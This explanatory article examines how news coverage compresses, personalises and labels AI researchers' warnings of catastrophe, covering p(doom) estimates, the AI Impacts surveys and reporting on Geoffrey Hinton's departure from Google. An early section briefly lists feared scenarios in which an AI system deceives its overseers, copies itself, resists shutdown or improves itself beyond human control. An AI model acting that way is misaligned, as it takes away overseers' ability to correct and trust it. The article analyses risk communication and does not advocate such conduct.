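# How the press amplifies and distorts AI researchers' warnings of catastrophe

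## How an AI researcher's warning becomes a news story

Since 2023, many of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI), or who study how to make it safe, have warned that it could cause a catastrophe. They can publish a paper, post on social media, talk to a journalist, or go to an official body such as a regulator or a parliamentary committee. The press reaches far more people than any official body, but it usually changes the warning. Some changes are harmless, but others alter the claim itself, turning a conditional guess into a forecast, or a disagreement about evidence into a quarrel between frightened people and people with a commercial interest.

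### What researchers fear, and what p(doom) measures

In this debate, catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or social collapse. Human extinction is the extreme case, and a person can fear a catastrophe without expecting extinction.

The September 2026 Axios explainer *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists the main fears. People could misuse powerful AI to design biological weapons, launch cyberattacks or cripple infrastructure. Developers could lose control of a system that deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists shutdown. The "nightmare scenario" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with less and less human work, until nobody can follow or contain the process. It could end in superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at almost every mental task. The proposed safeguard is alignment,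 the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Paul Christiano, who once led that work at OpenAI, wrote that without more robust alignment he expected people to lose control of a superintelligence permanently, and added, "If that happens then most people could die." His warning depends on alignment not becoming more robust and on people permanently losing control, and even then he wrote that most people "could" die, not that humanity would go extinct.

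Researchers often express their fear as a number called p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The term began as shorthand, and partly as a dark joke, among AI researchers and an online community devoted to the study of reasoning, and newspapers began using it in 2023. The number expresses the strength of one person's belief and is not a measurement, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

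The meaning of an estimate also depends on which outcome it covers. In April 2023 Christiano gave about a 50% chance that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. That same year Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20%. He based this partly on a 50% chance that AI would reach human level within a decade and a better than 50% chance that AI or its users would turn the technology against humanity at scale. His estimate was therefore low in large part because he was unsure that AI would reach human level in time, and the risk it implies is higher if AI does.

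Printing risk estimates side by side hides differences in what they measure. Axios set Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction next to a 25% from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, for things going "really, really badly", which could mean something much less severe than extinction. The article also points out that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while a passenger who heard that figure from Boeing's head of safety would get off the plane. The passenger's reaction is reasonable, because someone who says 10% but is very unsure of it still believes in a risk that nobody would accept from an aircraft.

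### From the researcher's words to the rebuttal

In a hypothetical case, a researcher leaves an AI company and posts a long explanation. She estimates that if companies build superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, there is a 5% to 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2050, which she defines as the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

A reporter who reads the post has to decide what is new in it. Researchers have made the argument for years, but the resignation is new and the number may be too, so the story opens with those. The reporter usually cuts the definition at this point, because it takes a sentence to explain and the familiar word "doom" seems to mean the same thing.

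Commercial pressure also influences which stories journalists choose. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology coverage and a severe critic of AI-risk warnings, asked journalists why dark AI stories do so well. Ryan Heath told her he wasn't surprised that the negative scenario gets more clicks, but he also defended the preference, saying that congratulating a company on its AI holds nobody to account. She also cites a 2024 essay by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who argued that competition discourages nuanced reporting because shallow or sensational technology stories cost less to produce and often draw more readers. These are impressions rather than measurements, and an opponent of the warnings collected them, but they come from working journalists who know how the trade chooses its stories.

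An editor usually writes the headline, often without having spoken to the researcher, and has room for about ten words. Editors tend to cut the range and the condition, so "Between 5% and 20%, if" becomes "20%". Six days after Christiano published his estimates, for example, the Independent ran the headline "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". It gave the larger figure but left out the ten-year period and the condition that somebody first builds powerful AI, and it described a former head of alignment as ChatGPT's creator.

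The word "could" is a hedge short enough for a headline, but it can mean a chance of one in a million or one in two. In 2023 the Guardian headed an article on worst-case scenarios with a line from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades: "Everyone on Earth could fall over dead in the same second." According to Freethink, the Guardian's Steve Rose later tweeted that the worst cases had drawn five times as many readers as the best cases. This is a single comparison at one newspaper, from a tweet that has since disappeared, but editors who see such figures have an obvious reason to publish more articles like it.

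Broadcasters often start from the headline. A presenter asks the researcher whether AI will kill us all, or how likely she thinks that is, and she has half a minute to answer. A careful answer sounds evasive, but if she gives a short one, she herself leaves out the condition attached to her warning. That omission is much harder to correct because there is a recording of her making it.

Then somebody posts a screenshot of the headline, or a clip of the interview, without the link or the date, so an old estimate can circulate as a new one. The warning may gain most of its reach at this stage, both in how many people see it and in which decision-makers do. Platforms measure reach in views, but not everyone who views a post reads it, and few people who see the screenshot will go on to the original post.

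Critics then respond to the version they have seen, and they shorten it too. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, a polemic from spring 2023, Weiss-Blatt quoted Yudkowsky's phrase about being willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In her next paragraph, she turned this into a demand that "data centers should be bombed", dropping the condition that the datacenter be "rogue".

By now the invented warning might read: "AI doomer who stormed out of top lab gives humanity 20% chance of being wiped out." Three things have happened to it:

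- **Compression of uncertainty** is the loss of ranges, conditions, definitions or time limits as people retell a claim. The top of the range has become the estimate, the "if" and the year 2050 have gone, and a tenth of humanity has become all of it.
- **Personalisation** means reporting a dispute about evidence as a story about the people in it, their motives and their quarrels. The researcher left and explained why; in the headline she "stormed out".
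- **Labelling** puts the speaker into a type before the reader has met her argument. Here the label is "doomer".

Of these, only compression always loses information. Who the researcher is and what she gave up to speak can be fair evidence of how seriously to take her warning.

### Why some warnings spread

Two older theories, neither of them about AI, help explain why newspapers put one warning on their front pages but not another very similar one.

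*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor can cause great public alarm. One of its examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The radioactivity released was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and more opposition to nuclear power. The paper borrows from communications theory the idea that a message passes through a series of "stations". These include the scientist who assesses the risk, the news media, activist groups, public agencies and circles of friends. People at each station strengthen, weaken, add or delete signals, and in effect pass on a new message that suits their institution's rules and the interests they expect their audience to have.

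Some experimental evidence supports this. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a 2015 experiment by Moussaid and colleagues, who passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain of people and found that the risk grew in the retelling. The participants had no headlines to write, so the effect may differ in a newsroom.

Kasperson and colleagues named four features of information that can amplify a risk: its volume, how much people dispute it, its dramatisation and its symbolic associations. When experts argue in public, people grow less sure that anyone understands the hazard, and those who already fear it are likely to fear it more. Rebutting a warning can therefore increase alarm. The same article lists events that the public tends to read as signals of something worse, including a resignation "in conscience", which people take to mean that managers are concealing the risk and can't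 be trusted. This partly explains why reporters lead with the resignation, but the suspicion of concealment doesn't fit AI companies neatly, since the head of Anthropic has publicly put the risk at 25%.

Public concern about a risk can also be weakened, which is called attenuation. The public took little interest in indoor radon or in driving without seat belts, although both dangers were well documented. In *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, Kasperson (2012) restated the theory and kept attenuation as part of it. A warning about AI that editors pass over as science fiction would be an example of attenuation.

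The theory is meant to explain why the public departs from an expert assessment of a risk, but AI experts have no common assessment. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put p(doom) below 0.01%, and Yudkowsky puts his above 95%. Kasperson and colleagues also reject any division between a "true" risk and a socially "distorted" one. Their framework therefore cannot show whether the press makes too much of AI catastrophe. Comparing a headline with the researcher's own words to see what has changed is a more modest test and much easier to apply.

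Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe a different mechanism, the availability cascade. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In a cascade, someone voices a belief about a risk, others repeat it, and each repetition makes the belief easier to recall and so more plausible to the next listener. Some people join in because they know little about the risk and treat others' apparent beliefs as information. Others join in, or keep their doubts to themselves, because they want approval or fear censure. Activists, companies and officials who understand the process can try to start it by picking out vivid incidents and giving them to journalists. Kuran and Sunstein call them "availability entrepreneurs" and think that many, perhaps most, more or less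 believe what they claim.

Their example of holiday suicides shows how well-meaning people can spread false claims. Around Christmas, the American media typically run stories about a seasonal rise in suicide, although the rate is not unusually high then. The stories come from suicide hotlines, which find it a good season for raising money, and reporters may not check them. Yet the money may save more lives than are lost because of the publicity.

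The belief that a cascade spreads can be true. Kuran and Sunstein say a cascade can draw overdue attention to a neglected problem, and they describe how social pressure can hold back a true warning. In their hypothetical example, global warming is serious, but people who say so are treated as fanatics. Those who agree stay quiet, and nobody acts until somebody breaks the silence. A researcher who shares a fear about AI can likewise stay quiet to avoid being called a "doomer".

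Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, applied the theory to an Anthropic researcher's resignation post of September 2026, which passed 100 million views. He wrote that a cascade can amplify a true warning exactly as readily as a false one, so the size of the audience did not make this researcher more credible than those who had said much the same before. By the same reasoning, sceptics can't treat a panic over a claim as evidence against it. "Exactly as readily" may be slightly too strong in general, because Kuran and Sunstein note that people with good information of their own can resist a cascade. That should slow false claims about things people can check for themselves, but hardly anyone can check a claim about superintelligence.

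Kuran and Sunstein proposed peer review, cost-benefit analysis and a public website of risk information to protect policy from harmful cascades of public alarm. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied to Sunstein's work on risk that public attitudes express cultural values as well as errors, and that regulation should respect those values while remaining rational. Their objection also applies to AI, since a person who hears "10%" and is angry that a private company should impose such a risk on everyone may understand the probability correctly.

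### Where "doomer" and "criti-hype" come from

In the 2010s, "doomer" referred to members of an online subculture who expected overpopulation, oil depletion or some other global problem to end in collapse. By spring 2023 it had become a mostly dismissive label for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely. LeCun, then at Meta, compared "AI doomism" to an apocalyptic religion.

Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, asked that April whether he counted as a doomer, since he doubted that robots would take over but feared that machine-made misinformation would undermine democracy. Weiss-Blatt answered in Techdirt that he did not. She said a doomer had to meet every item on a list that included making up scenarios, not bothering with evidence, and asking frightened people for money. By that definition, calling someone a doomer assumes that they have no evidence, which is the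 point in dispute. Ordinary use is looser. The headline on Lichtenberg's article includes the phrase "AI doomer moment", although he left open whether the warning was true.

The other common response is to call the warning hype, meaning that it exaggerates AI's power, often to the benefit of the company that builds it. Weiss-Blatt made this charge against OpenAI: "The paranoia is the marketing." *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) uses the philosopher Placani's definition of hype, "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", and counts news articles and viral posts among the things that create it.

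The charge of "criti-hype" is aimed at critics, who may have nothing to sell. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word in 2021, and *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) gives his meaning as criticism "which both needs and feeds on hype". *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of software that supposedly reads emotions from people's faces or voices. A campaigner who warns that governments will use this software for mass manipulation has accepted the makers' claim that it works, and may speed its adoption in hiring. Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the word to warnings of AI catastrophe.

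Both charges assume that the technology lacks the power in question. The critics have good grounds for saying so about emotion-reading software. Whether it is true of the most advanced AI systems depends on the date. Weiss-Blatt wrote in 2023, and by September 2026 Axios was reporting "breathtaking leaps" within a year in autonomy, cyber capability and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Those leaps do not establish that a catastrophe is coming, but they make it harder to dismiss the capabilities as sales talk. A company's profit from a warning is only a reason to check the warning with someone else.

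### Official channels

An official channel is a body that can receive a warning without publicity. It may be a regulator, such as the European Commission's AI Office; a government institute that tests AI systems, such as Britain's AI Security Institute; an accredited evaluator, which is an outside body with authority to examine a company's systems; or a legislature. In September 2026, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders was convening fellow senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". In some places whistleblower law protects employees who come forward. An official can ask what the number in a warning means and what it assumes, so the warning's conditions are more likely to be preserved. But officials also choose which parts of a risk to address. Kasperson and colleagues write that in 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency, under public pressure over food and water, focused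 on exposure to a fumigant through those two routes, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. Official channels can also create publicity. Kuran and Sunstein describe a common pattern in which an interest group briefs members of Congress, who then hold a hearing where the group can testify in front of the press.

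## The survey figure reported as the view of half of AI researchers

In 2023 campaigners began telling audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. The claim, one of the most repeated warnings about AI, soon reached the opinion pages of the New York Times and Time. It comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, which has polled published AI researchers four times since 2016.

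### From 81 people to "half of AI researchers"

For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Katja Grace and her colleagues wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. They received 738 replies, some partial, for a response rate of 17%. AI Impacts warned in the questionnaire that many questions involved "substantial uncertainties" and asked people for their "current best guesses".

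Each person saw only some of the questions. One group estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that humans would be unable to control advanced AI and that this would lead to the same outcome. Their median was 10%. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. AI Impacts noticed this and suggested that the cause was either chance or a known tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one.

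Nirit Weiss-Blatt went through the survey's data for Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* and found 149 answers to the general question and 162 to the one about control. She quoted Melanie Mitchell's observation that only 81 people had put the probability at 10% or higher. The "half" must come from the question about control, since 81 is half of 162. It can't come from the general question, where a median of 5% means that at least 75 of the 149 answered 5% or less. Those 81 people are 11% of everyone who replied to the survey and about 2% of everyone AI Impacts wrote to.

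Weiss-Blatt calls the "half" claim false and is particularly scornful of the small number of answers, but this is the weaker part of her case. AI Impacts assigned the questions largely at random, so 162 answers are a reasonable guide to what all 738 respondents would have said, give or take about eight percentage points. Generalizing from respondents to "AI researchers" is much less secure, because it assumes that the 83% who didn't reply think like those who did, and that authors at two conferences represent the whole field. The result also depends on which question a campaigner quotes. On the general question, about half of those asked put the risk at 5% or less.

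The figure changed further as people passed it on. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin mentioned it three times in *The AI Dilemma*, an online video from April 2023. They attributed it to half of "over 700 top academics and researchers", but that was the total for the whole survey, not the number who answered this question. In a Twitter thread promoting the video, Harris posted a picture of a crashed aeroplane and wrote that "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES", with no mention of disempowerment. Harris and Raskin also used the survey in a New York Times article with the historian Yuval Harari, and Max Tegmark made the same claim in Time.

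Weiss-Blatt asked both publications for a correction, but she too shortened the claim. Her closing paragraphs say that "half of all AI researchers" believe human extinction is coming. None of the 81 had to believe this to answer as they did, since a person who gives extinction a 10% chance thinks it 90% likely not to happen.

### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey on a larger scale in October 2023. The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Nearly every respondent answered one of three versions of the extinction question, including a new version that set a limit of 100 years.

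| Cause of "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 2022: answers | 2022: mean / median | 2023: answers | 2023: mean / median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149 | 15.7% / 5% | 1,321 | 16.2% / 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 162 | 20.5% / 10% | 661 | 19.4% / 10% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | not asked | | 655 | 14.4% / 5% |

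The means are roughly two to three times the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Neither the mean nor the median shows how much respondents disagreed. On the general question in 2023, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points.

Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. The higher figure must be for the question about control, since the other two had medians of 5%. Four times as many people answered that question this time, and about half of them still gave 10% or more, which meant about 340 people instead of 81. The average answer to the narrower question was again higher, by 3.2 points, and with samples this large, chance is no longer a good explanation for this odd result. People seem to find the outcome more likely when the question includes a way it might come about.

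Respondents also answered a broader question, in which they were to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They assigned probabilities to five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. It was given at least 5% by 57.8% of respondents. The share giving it at least 10% fell from 48% the year before to 38%, which reporters could have presented as a sign that AI researchers were becoming less afraid.

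Wording can have much larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude between two ways of asking. The lower estimates came from people who had first seen the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 2025 reply to critics of the surveys, Grace answers that only one study has found so extreme an effect, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a fair point about typing errors, but it does less to show that 5% is a settled opinion.

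Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described the headlines of January 2024 as all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. IFLScience kept the words about disempowerment but called 5% the "mean" prediction, when the mean was 16.2%. In TIME that September, Pillay (2024) wrote that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise AI safety research, but in the survey, 70% thought society should prioritise it more than it does now.

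Journalists did not introduce every error. In one passage, Grace and colleagues describe people who gave "greater than 10%", although the figures count everyone who gave 10% or higher. The difference can be large because people tend to give round numbers such as 10%. AI Impacts also wrote "over 10%" in its social media announcement, which DailyAI reproduced, though it did include the words "human extinction or similar".

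The survey could also have supported quite different stories. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level machines were more likely than bad ones. Of the 671 people asked about other people's fears, almost 55% thought concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The headline "Most AI researchers say fear of AI rests on misunderstanding" would have been no less faithful to the data than the ones that appeared.

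### Why "extinction" is the wrong summary

Humanity could be permanently and severely disempowered without going extinct. Billions of people might still be alive, perhaps even in comfort, but they would have lost control over their future and couldn't get it back. This could happen without mass death or social collapse. Many people would consider it about as bad as extinction, which is why AI Impacts grouped the two together, but a newspaper reader who sees the word "extinction" will not be thinking of disempowerment.

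The answers can't be split into separate figures for extinction and disempowerment. Someone who wrote 10% may have meant 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse, or may have thought extinction impossible. The combined figure is therefore only an upper limit on the probability that person gives to extinction. Grace accepts this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and says that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. She cites some evidence that literal extinction accounts for a small part of the total, since several respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments. Headline writers can easily drop the word "or", and doing so changes the claim more than any confusion over means and medians.

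### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the 20,000 people invited to take the survey in 2023. He read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that once people grant this assumption, almost any result can support an alarming conclusion.

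He is right about the broader question with its five outcomes. But the three questions behind the 5% and 10% figures contain no such assumption, so a researcher who thought human-level machines would never exist could answer zero. The assumption doesn't seem to have raised the numbers either. People who made it gave the worst outcome 9% on average, while the averages for the three questions ran from 14% to 19%. However, having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have lowered the 9% figure.

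Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were carrying out a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to back up their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part and regretted it, objected that the questions never specified how AI would kill everyone. Grace replied to Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that there should be at least one survey about it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* she concedes more to the critics, saying that the forecasts are rough estimates and that there is little reason to think them highly reliable. She argues that they are useful because people had often claimed nobody working in AI was worried, and the survey shows this to be untrue.

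I think the survey is good evidence that many researchers don't dismiss the risk, but it does little to establish that the risk is 5% or 10%.

Dietterich's refusal also raises the possibility that sceptics read the questions and leave, which would make the remaining respondents more worried than the field as a whole. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that her team paid people to take part, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought also had a median of 5%, so committed worriers can't account for that figure. The 15% who replied may still differ from the 85% who didn't. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, added that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

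A self-selected audience can give very different numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when organisers put a version of the general question to people attending an event at Harvard, their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and asked more than two years later, but the main reason for the difference is probably that people who worry about AI go to events about it.

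Critics have also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations in effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Weiss-Blatt wrote in 2023 that it was no coincidence that no peer-reviewed journal had published the 2022 survey. The funding is a reason to check the method, and reviewers have since done so for the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, which published the 2022 and 2023 surveys together in October 2025, in a paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

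### The newest survey and its retellings

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives the details. The team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the companies building the most advanced AI are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to invite.

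On the general question, the median rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. "Researchers double their estimate" would be true of the median but misleading, because if many people answer either 5% or 10%, a modest change in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

Across all three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The "half" figure now rests on about 760 people, up from 81 in 2022, and no longer depends on choosing the most alarming wording. It has become a more accurate statement about the researchers who replied, provided that the speaker includes disempowerment.

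Some journalists did mention loss of power as well as extinction. Portfolio summarised the result as half of AI researchers seeing at least a 10% chance of human extinction or loss of power, and warned readers that the numbers were guesses about something without precedent. The Czech technology site SMARTmania did the same in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, and also printed the number of responses and the low response rate. Aaron Scher, a campaigner at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, left out loss of power when he told the broadcaster TVW in late 2026 that the median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all".

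The survey figure can also reappear as what looks like new evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and obtained a median of 10%. Kauk cautions that these answers are not independent judgments and probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts. A headline writer who leaves out that caution will make the result look like independent confirmation of the survey.

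Researchers who share an estimate of the risk also don't necessarily agree on a remedy. In December 2024, 34% of respondents said faster global progress would make them most optimistic, 34% said slower, and 29% said the current speed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a different survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two results don't show a rise in support from 34%, because the first question concerned AI progress in general and the second concerned only the most advanced systems.

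### "What worries you most?"

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Ananya Karanam, who did most of the manual sorting of replies into categories, found that only about 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Karanam calls the result "a clear corrective to the media hype surrounding existential risk".

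The 3% depends partly on how the team defined its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) as separate categories, whereas AI Impacts combines disempowerment with extinction. All three together come to at most 8.4%, still a small minority, and less if some replies fell into more than one category. The response rate, 4% according to AI Impacts, was also lower than in the AI Impacts surveys.

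Yet the UCL result doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures. If 100 researchers all think there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually destroy or disempower humanity, their median estimate is 10%. When asked what worries them most, 97 of them may still say criminals using AI for fraud, because it is already happening and they know what could be done about it. One newspaper can then report that researchers see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and another that only 3% of them worry about it most, and every researcher will have answered both questions truthfully.

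In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, Portfolio reports, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Half of the same respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more.

A sceptic could argue that people produce the 10% only because a questionnaire asks for a number, since anyone who seriously believed in a 10% chance of losing everything would worry about that before deepfakes. The effects of wording give this some support. But AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to the other respondents' or somewhat higher. If the number came only from not having thought about the question, theirs should have been lower, although people who already find the danger plausible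 are also more likely to spend time thinking about it.

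## Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement of 2023

The researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys were anonymous to newspaper readers. In May 2023 famous people put their names to two warnings, so reporters could write about the people as well as the claims. On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and was warning of the dangers of AI. On 30 May a non-profit published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction, signed by Hinton, hundreds of other experts and the heads of several leading AI companies.

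### Why Hinton said he left

Hinton, then 75, had worked since the 1970s on neural networks, the mathematical models loosely based on the brain that underlie today's chatbots. He joined Google in 2013, when it bought his company for $44 million. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) summarised his Times interview on the day it appeared. Hinton feared that fake text and images would leave the average person unable to tell what was true, that AI might take away more than the "drudge work", and that "bad actors" would be hard to stop. He thought companies should not scale up the technology until they understood whether they could control it. He also called Google a "proper steward" of AI.

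Hinton objected to the Times article the same day. In a tweet reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), he wrote that the reporter, Cade Metz, "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He said he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", which had "acted very responsibly".

Hinton complained about an implication and did not claim that Metz had misquoted him. Readers may well have drawn the implication themselves, because a resignation on grounds of conscience invites the suspicion of concealment that Kasperson and colleagues described, and a kind word about the employer may not dispel it.

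WHDH, a Boston television station, carried the correction, as did Republic World (2023) in India and the German broadcaster DW in *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*. But DW also quoted Hinton as saying that AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity". Those words come from an open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in AI development, and Hinton had declined to sign it.

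Eight days after the tweet, Hinton was still correcting the story. In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he complained that everybody wanted to say he had left because Google was doing bad things, which was "more or less the opposite of the truth". When the interviewer asked what he could say now that he couldn't have said a few months earlier, he answered, "Not much, really." He thought it dishonest to take a company's money and ignore its interests when talking to the media, and he said his praise of Google was more credible now that it no longer paid him.

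### "Regrets his life's work"

Prakash's headline said that Hinton "regrets his life's work" because it can be hard to stop bad actors. Fortune (2023) repeated this as fact the next day. Metz had made a weaker claim. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reported from his article that Hinton "partly regrets" the advance he made, and Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* also kept the qualification.

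Hinton's own words in the interview were even milder. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Joshua Rothman, who profiled him for the New Yorker, said on the radio in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that he "doesn't regret what he did". In December 2024, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024), Hinton said he felt no guilty regret, meaning regret for something a person knew at the time to be wrong. He would do the same again in the same circumstances, but wished he had thought about safety earlier. Someone who says all this may still partly regret how things turned out, but the headline left out that distinction.

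The headline also emphasized a danger that was not Hinton's main concern. He told PBS that fake videos and lost jobs were severe threats, but that "the main thing" he was talking about was the risk of AI becoming more intelligent than people and taking control. He gave three reasons for changing his mind about how soon this might happen. A Google chatbot called PaLM could explain why jokes were funny, which he had long treated as a test of understanding. ChatGPT held thousands of times more knowledge than any person, although its network had about a trillion connections and a brain has about 100 trillion. Thousands of copies of one model can also learn from different data and share the results by copying their connection strengths. He reckoned that the copies could exchange trillions of bits a second, while people exchange hundreds through sentences.

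Some of this reached the general press. Fortune's report of 2 May quoted Hinton comparing copies of an AI model to 10,000 people who all instantly know whatever one of them learns. But an inventor turning against his invention was still an easier story to tell. When Hinton won the Nobel Prize in physics, Fortune (2024) opened its article by calling him "a walking paradox". Two months later, he said he would do the work again.

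In the short term, Hinton's personal story drew a very large audience. Within days, Elon Musk and the White House were asking him for advice, according to *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (Royle, 2023). By the end of the month, the rapper Snoop Dogg was discussing Hinton's warnings in a clip that made Hinton laugh, as Allyn (2023) reported for NPR.

### One estimate, several meanings

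Hinton did not put a number on the risk in any of the spring 2023 interviews described here. In March, a CBS interviewer asked him about the chance of AI wiping out humanity. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* gives his full answer. Hinton laughed, said it was "not inconceivable", and added that sensible people would develop AI so that it didn't happen. He worried about a political system that "needs everybody to be sensible".

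Newspapers now attach a range of 10–20% to Hinton's name. In June 2024, in a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, he said he actually thought the risk was above 50%. He preferred to say 10–20% because other people thought it lower, and he wanted to take account of the opinions of everybody he knew. An editor who prints that range next to a sceptic's estimate, as if the two were independent, counts sceptical opinion twice, because Hinton's range already includes it.

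| Occasion | What Hinton said | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS, March 2023 | "not inconceivable" | AI wiping out humanity | none given |
| PBS, May 2023 | "possible" | no people left, only digital intelligences | a few hundred years |
| METR, June 2024 | above 50% himself; 10–20% allowing for others' views | "the existential threat" | none given |
| BBC Radio 4, December 2024 | 10–20% | human extinction | three decades |
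| BBC Newsnight, September 2026 | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI killing all humans | a decade, in the question |

In December 2024, Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations* reported that Hinton believed the chances of AI wiping out humanity were growing. Macao News (2024) said he had "upped" his estimate from 10% to as much as 20%. But he had given METR the same 10% to 20% range six months earlier. His Radio 4 statement did add a clear outcome and a time limit. The phrase "the existential threat" is vaguer, because Hinton had told PBS it meant AI taking control, which people might survive.

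On 9 September 2026 the Newsnight presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton about an Anthropic researcher's prediction that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* gives the fullest account of his hedges. He said it would be "very foolish" to put the risk at 1% and that 10% seemed to him "not an unreasonable estimate", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". When Derbyshire repeated the figure, he said yes, and she replied, "Wow... oh my God."

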